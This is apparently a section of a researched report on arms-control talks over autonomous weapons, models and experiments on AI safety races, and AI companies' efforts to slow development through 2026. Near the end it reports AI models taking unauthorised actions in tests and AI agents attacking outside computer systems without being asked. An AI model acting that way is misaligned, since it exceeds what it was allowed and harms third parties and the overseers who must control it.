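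China's position is less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but in September the Chinese delegate had asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly, as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such weapons.

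### The votes in New York

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, where all members deal with disarmament before the full Assembly votes, approved its first resolution on the subject in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The later figures come from the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

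| Vote | Main request | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 166 | 3 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations | 164 | 6 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 |

Support hardly changed even though the requests became more ambitious, but the group of opponents changed. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution, while the United States voted for it. In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against.

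Support for a binding treaty is weaker than the 163 votes make it appear. A government gives up very little by voting for a resolution, and some governments that want negotiations would prefer a non-binding agreement. Many UN members also have no vote in the CCW.

### A treaty without the main producers

The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate one by themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions.

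The CCW itself offers a less familiar route. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties (at least 65) can call a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if nearly all of them were willing to call one. Panama has suggested exploring this option. But other supporters of binding rules may hesitate, since South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the discussion outside the convention.

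A treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel refused to join could still help keep autonomous weapons from spreading. Members would stop buying them, and could ban their companies from exporting guidance modules to anyone who might use them to hunt people. Banks and engineers would have a reason to avoid the business, even in countries outside the treaty. But the treaty would not remove autonomous weapons from Ukraine, and would do little about the competition in speed between the great powers.

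Members with dangerous neighbours might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons. Five countries near Russia have already left the mine ban. The military case for autonomous weapons may be stronger than the case for mines, because autonomous interceptors could be the best defence against a mass drone attack. The two-part proposal has an advantage over a complete ban in this respect, since it would let members keep interceptors that attack drones.

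### Whether existing law is enough

In September Russia said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Existing law does apply to these weapons, although that doesn't settle whether further restrictions are needed. Armies already have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

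But people have to make these judgements, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Suppose an officer launches a drone at noon to search an empty road for military trucks, and at two o'clock it finds one next to a bus full of refugees. The officer's judgement was sound at noon. Existing law does not specify how long that judgement remains valid, but a treaty could set a limit.

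Russia also accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Austria warned that this would produce many national interpretations of the same law. But a new treaty would not help much against armies that intend to break the law. The Russian pilots who hunted civilians in the Kherson region, for example, were already committing crimes under existing rules.

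### Whether anyone can define these weapons

For years this was a good objection, because governments could not agree whether to include old defensive guns or only machines that did not yet exist. It has been much weaker since September, when the expert group, including Russia and the United States, agreed on a working description. The American delegate praised the description as flexible and clear.

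In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. He also said that a weapon need not count as autonomous if officers choose a particular formation for it to attack, such as five tanks they have already found. It does count if they give it a category, such as any tank in the valley, and it works out which objects to attack.

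The description covers a drone that can search for its own targets, even if its crew always flies it by hand. Armies may therefore find that the term covers much of what they own, which is a reason to write the restrictions carefully. Turkey also insisted that the description did not commit anyone to using it in future.

### Whether anyone can check the software

Verification is the most serious practical problem, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. An army could show inspectors a fleet with automatic targeting disabled and turn it back on the next day with an update. Inspectors are unlikely to see the code, since Turkey said in September that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data. Even with full access, they could not tell what a neural network would attack by reading it. They would have to test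 it in many situations and could still miss an important one.

Even a ban on use would be harder to police than the bans on gas and blinding lasers, because the victims of a drone strike can't tell whether a person or a program chose them.

A treaty could still make cheating harder by requiring armies to keep tamper-resistant records of who chose each target and when, and to produce them after a credible accusation. This is one reason the loss of the reference to traceability matters. Drones also often end up in enemy hands because many crash or fail to explode. Investigators can examine a captured drone's cameras, processors and memory, though encryption may hide the software. Records and captured drones would not reveal every violation, but they might expose a government that used prohibited weapons thousands of times.

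A treaty needs more verification when states could gain more by cheating. A state that secretly kept a few drones for hunting people would probably not win a war with them, so a limit on such drones can survive with weak inspections. Limits on machine speed may need checks that nobody yet knows how to carry out, because a state whose defences reacted in seconds might win a war against a rival whose defences waited for a human.

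### Whether powerful states accept limits only after building the weapons

The history of arms control gives this argument some support. The naval powers limited battleships after building them in large numbers, and the superpowers did the same with intermediate-range missiles. But states banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, so states don't have to build up a weapon before they agree to limit it.

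It can also make agreement harder. Once an army has built its tactics, budget and suppliers around a weapon, many people have reasons to defend it. Droege said that if governments leave autonomous weapons unregulated now, "it will be much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle". The American votes fit this view. Washington supported the first resolution in 2023 but opposed the latest one while asking Congress for a far larger drone programme. The change of president in 2025 may explain as much of the shift as the weapons do.

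It is mostly too late for states to agree in advance on limits for the weapons already flying over Ukraine. Even if the great powers will consider limits only after seeing the results of using such weapons, a finished treaty text would still be useful, because they could take it up after a war or a bad accident without spending another decade on definitions.

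## Models and experiments on racing at the expense of safety, 2013–2026

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side chooses only whether to build a weapon. A company or government developing powerful AI also chooses how carefully to build it, and being careful takes time. Since 2013, game theorists and economists have used mathematical models to work out how much safety rivals would give up for speed. Researchers can use these models to find which assumptions lead to a reckless or a cautious race, but they can't use them to measure the danger, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

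### A race in which the winner sets the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
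- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

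Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both had started at 0.9, a team would have gained more than it lost by cutting its safety slightly.

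When nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. With five teams instead of two, each wins only a fifth of the time, so extra risk lowers its expected payoff by less, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same. Safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Halving enmity in the two-team case leads both teams to choose complete safety.

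Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1.5, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1.5, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1.5, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
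| Two teams, *µ* = 3, *e* = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know their own capability. A team that knows it is weak can win only if its rival is weak too, so it gives up nearly all its safety for that chance. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead of weaker ones, and each stronger team does the same in turn. In the first row, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.75.

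When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.25. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to zero to overtake it, making disaster certain, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.15.

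Information is harmful only on average, however. In about one race in nine in the first row, the leader discovers that it is far enough ahead to take no risk at all. (Real governments may not use a lead this way, as the American missile build-up after 1961 showed.)

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

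In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model to reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same resources among more firms increases the overall share spent on speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Mergers can sometimes help, but they also give the remaining firms more power.

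### Gan's two reasons for racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast labs develop AI rather than which precautions they choose. Three labs pass through a critical period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. Moving faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three.

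One reason labs hurry is that they are competing for a commercial prize. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If all three labs sped up equally, nobody's odds would change, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from hurrying for this reason. The other reason is that each lab counts only its own loss, even though speeding up endangers its rivals as well as itself. Economists call this an externality.

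The effects of the two reasons multiply. Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, 0.25% from receiving the payoff earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. But the lab bears only a third of the total loss it risks by hurrying, so it accepts another month of delay only if the delay would cut the industry's hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Hazard here is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, each conditional on no catastrophe before that month. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 points.

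| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the critical period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

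None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that share. The first row is therefore mostly an input, and the other rows follow from it. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs race at the assumed speed.

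How much the contest adds to the risk is also uncertain. Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the labs first took full account of the danger they cause to others, removing the prize would then close only 39% of it. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% in the scenario with a 25% risk.

The 69-month figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. That is why labs under the common rule take less than four times as long even though they cut research to less than an 800th of its former share. By the end they would own about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start. Investors would probably buy fewer chips if research nearly stopped, and the same rule would then cause a much longer delay. The row with a 12-month limit is closer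 to something governments might try, and it leaves the risk at 47%.

### What one lab, an auditor or open publication could do

If one of Gan's labs adopts the common rule's research share by itself, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds every lab. But by Gan's formulas, the lab's own chance of the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even allowing for the better chance of survival, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. Under a common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple.

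This partly supports the claim that a participant cannot stop alone. The lab can stop, and everyone is safer when it does, but stopping would hurt its business. Owners who also cared about the public might accept that loss.

Audits help less than they first appear to, because safer labs have less reason to go slowly. In Gan's calculation, every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The racing labs then increased capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only to 53.6%. With the same share for safety under a common rule, it fell to 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. The audits might still reduce the danger, but the calculation does not test how well they work. It assumes that they would increase safety research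 fivefold, which the accord does not require.

In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would take account of all the danger it added.

This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information raises the risk, because Armstrong's teams learn how good their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' work, whereas Gan's labs share their work. Real publication would fall well short of the ideal, since labs could delay it or keep some research private, and foreign competitors would benefit too. Gan also leaves out people who might deliberately use published methods to do harm, which was Bill Joy's main worry about technologies that depend on knowledge.

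### Models in which the race can stop

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share and keeps it throughout, so none can slow down because another has done so. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. The paper also assumes that danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at its own steady pace. The follower adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader can remove the risk for a while by pausing, which no single lab can do in Gan's model.

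Whether the firms race then depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. The extra profit from advancing together at full speed outweighs the danger.
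- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. This resembles the stag hunt.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. A leader would do better to slow down for a time even if its rival kept racing.

For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research runs at 90% of top speed instead, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less by waiting for it.

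A more dangerous technology makes the firms behave better only because they know the danger and would lose their own profits in a disaster. They consider only those profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to the public. A firm that underestimated the hazard might race when it should have paused.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose safety research moves at half of top speed and rivals can see only what a firm's AI could do a year ago. A firm that secretly races for that year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if rivals' information is too far out of date. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models could shorten the delay, which is a reason to let evaluators inside the labs.

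*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes instead that a firm that stops can never restart, and that only further progress is dangerous. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as the percentage by which another month would raise its profits is greater than the risk of losing them that month. If the month would raise profits by 1%, the firm stops once the risk exceeds 1%. When both firms can observe each other perfectly, each knows that if it stops at that point, the other will too, so neither goes further.

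That is a weak form of safety, since a firm would accept nearly a 1% chance of disaster for 1% more profit. The result also depends on a stop being believable, but a real company that kept its chips and staff could resume work within days.

If firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational and not the kind that never stops. With low trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either race or stop at once, and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first, but very fast monitoring removes this problem.

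### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything of economic value. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, with no risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and the harm from a catastrophe is *C*. The key assumption is that *C* can exceed 1, so a state may lose more from catastrophe than it would gain from victory.

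Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *s* the safety of racing (0.85), and *σ* the amount of luck in the result. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state will answer a pause with a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

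For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| | A mutual pause can last if *C* is above | Both states pause whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More luck in the result (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage to the winner (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they could race or pause, depending on trust and diplomacy. Equality helps them pause in this range. If *C* is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, the leader pauses but the other state races to catch up. A pause between equals can therefore fail when one of them gains a clear lead.

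The large loss assigned to catastrophe is less of a departure from the 2013 model than it looks. Players' choices depend on the relative size of their losses, so raising *C* has the same effect as lowering enmity in the older model. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 3, the equivalent enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), or a quarter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as catastrophe, which is a political judgement and cannot be settled mathematically.

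A state that "pauses" in these equations still has a chance of building superintelligence, and does so without risk, so the choice is between slow, safe development and fast, risky development. A permanent ban would be less attractive to both states than this pause, because it would give up the benefits of a safe win.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments see the potential harm as increasingly serious, and cite experts' warnings, American polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fair evidence of concern, but we can't infer from it how a president would weigh catastrophe against a rival's victory. Donald Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

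### People in a simulated race

All of these models assume that players calculate. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them race in anonymous pairs, with each person playing a technology company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Players got 2 points each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race.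 The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 of a standard deviation). They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict their behaviour, but it did not. A player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe at the average rate and won had about an even chance of losing everything.

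The 10% group played less safely than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers added that group later and it contained a very different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

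The maximum may have mattered so little because a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carries a risk of 10% in the 90% group and under 7% in the 60% group, so it is a good bet in both.

Players responded much more clearly to each other's choices. If a player had chosen Safe in the last round, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by more than 80%. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, the probability of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%.

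The effect of being behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a player who was equally likely to choose either from 50% to 57%. But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The first effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

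The finding most likely to apply outside the laboratory is that players respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often copy each other in the same way, and armies did too in Morrow's study of the laws of war. But players in the laboratory saw every choice their opponent made, while an AI company can see a rival's products much more easily than its safety work. A company might therefore react to what it fears a rival is doing, which could make matters worse.

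The setback also threatened only the winner. In the catastrophes that Gan and the other modellers have in mind, the loser and everyone else would suffer too, so a company could not protect itself just by being careful. Companies and states therefore have a reason to seek an agreement, which the players lacked. The players also could not have made an agreement, since they could not talk to each other and had two minutes for each decision.

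## The race among AI companies and the attempts to slow it, 2015–2026

AI companies, unlike players in laboratory games, can talk to each other and sign agreements. People who feared a careless race founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies now leading the field. In 2026 the heads of both called for a slowdown, after years of competing as hard as anyone.

### Companies founded to be careful

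In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. The email became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought.

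Many atomic scientists had joined the original Manhattan Project for a similar reason, but they were at war with the rival they feared. Altman and Musk were worried about a company that had bought a leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, the year before.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that a careful developer had to compete. To influence how AI affected society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because research on safety and policy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing and help a safety-conscious rival if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

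Staying at the front was expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, served as vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. His team also worked out "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. He and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, intending to develop AI more carefully.

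In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and tries to make careful practices an advantage in hiring and sales. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

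He also gives a research reason for working with the most capable models, known as frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the risks of older models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, safety researchers need access to frontier models, but that doesn't establish that they need their own company to build them.

### Whether the newcomers made the race faster

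Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy, because a leading company can pull its rivals further towards good practices but also speeds up the whole field.

The release of ChatGPT is the best evidence that a newcomer can speed up a race. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbots but was reluctant to release them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot. Google would probably have released one eventually, but OpenAI, which was founded partly to keep Google from racing ahead carelessly, caused it to move faster.

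Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This gained little time, because ChatGPT came out a few months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. That month Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4. By July he had announced his own AI company, xAI.

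OpenAI knew that its releases could affect the pace of AI development. The safety document published with GPT-4 reported that forecasters recruited by the company expected a further six-month delay to reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had already spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model after training, and it released GPT-4 without the further delay. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a newer model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but competitors were also releasing models more often by then.

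The companies' promises have a mixed record. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks, as Amodei's theory would predict. But in April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were advancing rapidly.

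Companies have copied each other's less demanding safety practices, such as publishing a framework or testing for dangerous abilities. The promise to stop would have been far harder to keep, and Anthropic gave it up because of competition. A race to the top can improve how companies build AI without making them less eager to build it first.

### The case for racing China and the case against

American companies and officials often justify speed by pointing to China. President Trump put the argument in its simplest form when he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", adding that there would probably be no second place. (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports the remark. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.)

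Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that describing AI development as a race could help start one. If officials treat AI as a contest with one winner, their counterparts abroad have reason to fear losing, and researchers who want to co-operate may look disloyal. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought a real race would tempt developers to neglect safety, and that winning it could concentrate power dangerously. Their argument about language is plausible, but language has probably mattered less than chips, export controls and the success of ChatGPT.

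"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of a race. They expect that if one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and if those failed, they could bomb the data centres. Each government would hold back because it expected sabotage, an arrangement the paper calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

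An important weakness of the analogy is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, while this kind of sabotage has to come before the harm. A government would need to judge, from incomplete intelligence, when a rival's project had gone too far. It could act too early or too late, and bombing a data centre might start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Sabotage would also be less effective against progress that came from better ideas instead of bigger data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack. Those steps would help, but they require some of the co-operation that deterrence is meant to replace.

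Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in "Against Racing to AGI" (2025) that racing is not in a powerful state's interest. They say it would leave less time for safety research and could frighten a nuclear-armed rival that believed it was about to lose for good. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and think co-operation, perhaps combined with careful deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much less risk. Their weakest assumption is that a deal is available, which depends on what China wants.

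### What China is pursuing

In 2017, China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, research, public services and homes. The plan sets targets for how widely people use AI, including 90% for some applications by 2030. No public document describes a state crash programme to build superintelligence first.

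Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek has said since its founding that it wants to build artificial general intelligence, and the head of Alibaba talked about superintelligence in 2025. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of whether China would slow down too, covered Zhipu and Moonshot, two more companies that keep producing new models. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. Beijing rejects the accusation and calls the technique common in the industry. If true, the accusation suggests that the companies are following closely behind, because distillation helps a developer catch up much more than take the lead.

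Chinese diplomacy can be interpreted in more than one way. At a summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and a global pact on governing it, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. Open-source models would suit a country that trails in AI, since they spread the leader's advantage. Asia Times reports that China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, and that Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared falling behind.

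Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted those talks to be technical instead of political. But Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. It had often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

On this evidence, China is competing hard but probably not sprinting for superintelligence, contrary to what American advocates of racing assume. China could have a secret programme that public documents don't reveal, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But Americans have also overestimated a rival before, when they feared a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

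### From the employees' letter to the September essay

In June 2026 Anthropic warned in a report that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

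In July, employees across the industry made a more modest request. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Their letter had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing for a slowdown but warn that an unnecessary one would delay benefits such as new medicines.

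Anthropic also briefly paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with all the leading companies showing the same restraint.

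Amodei published his plan on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI. The second was that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

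His plan had three steps:

1. Leading companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, to check their safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
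3. The United States and other democracies try to co-ordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Anthropic's main rival thus copied a new commitment almost at once, which is unusually direct evidence for the race to the top. Support for a limit on speed, the more demanding part, did not yet commit anyone to act.

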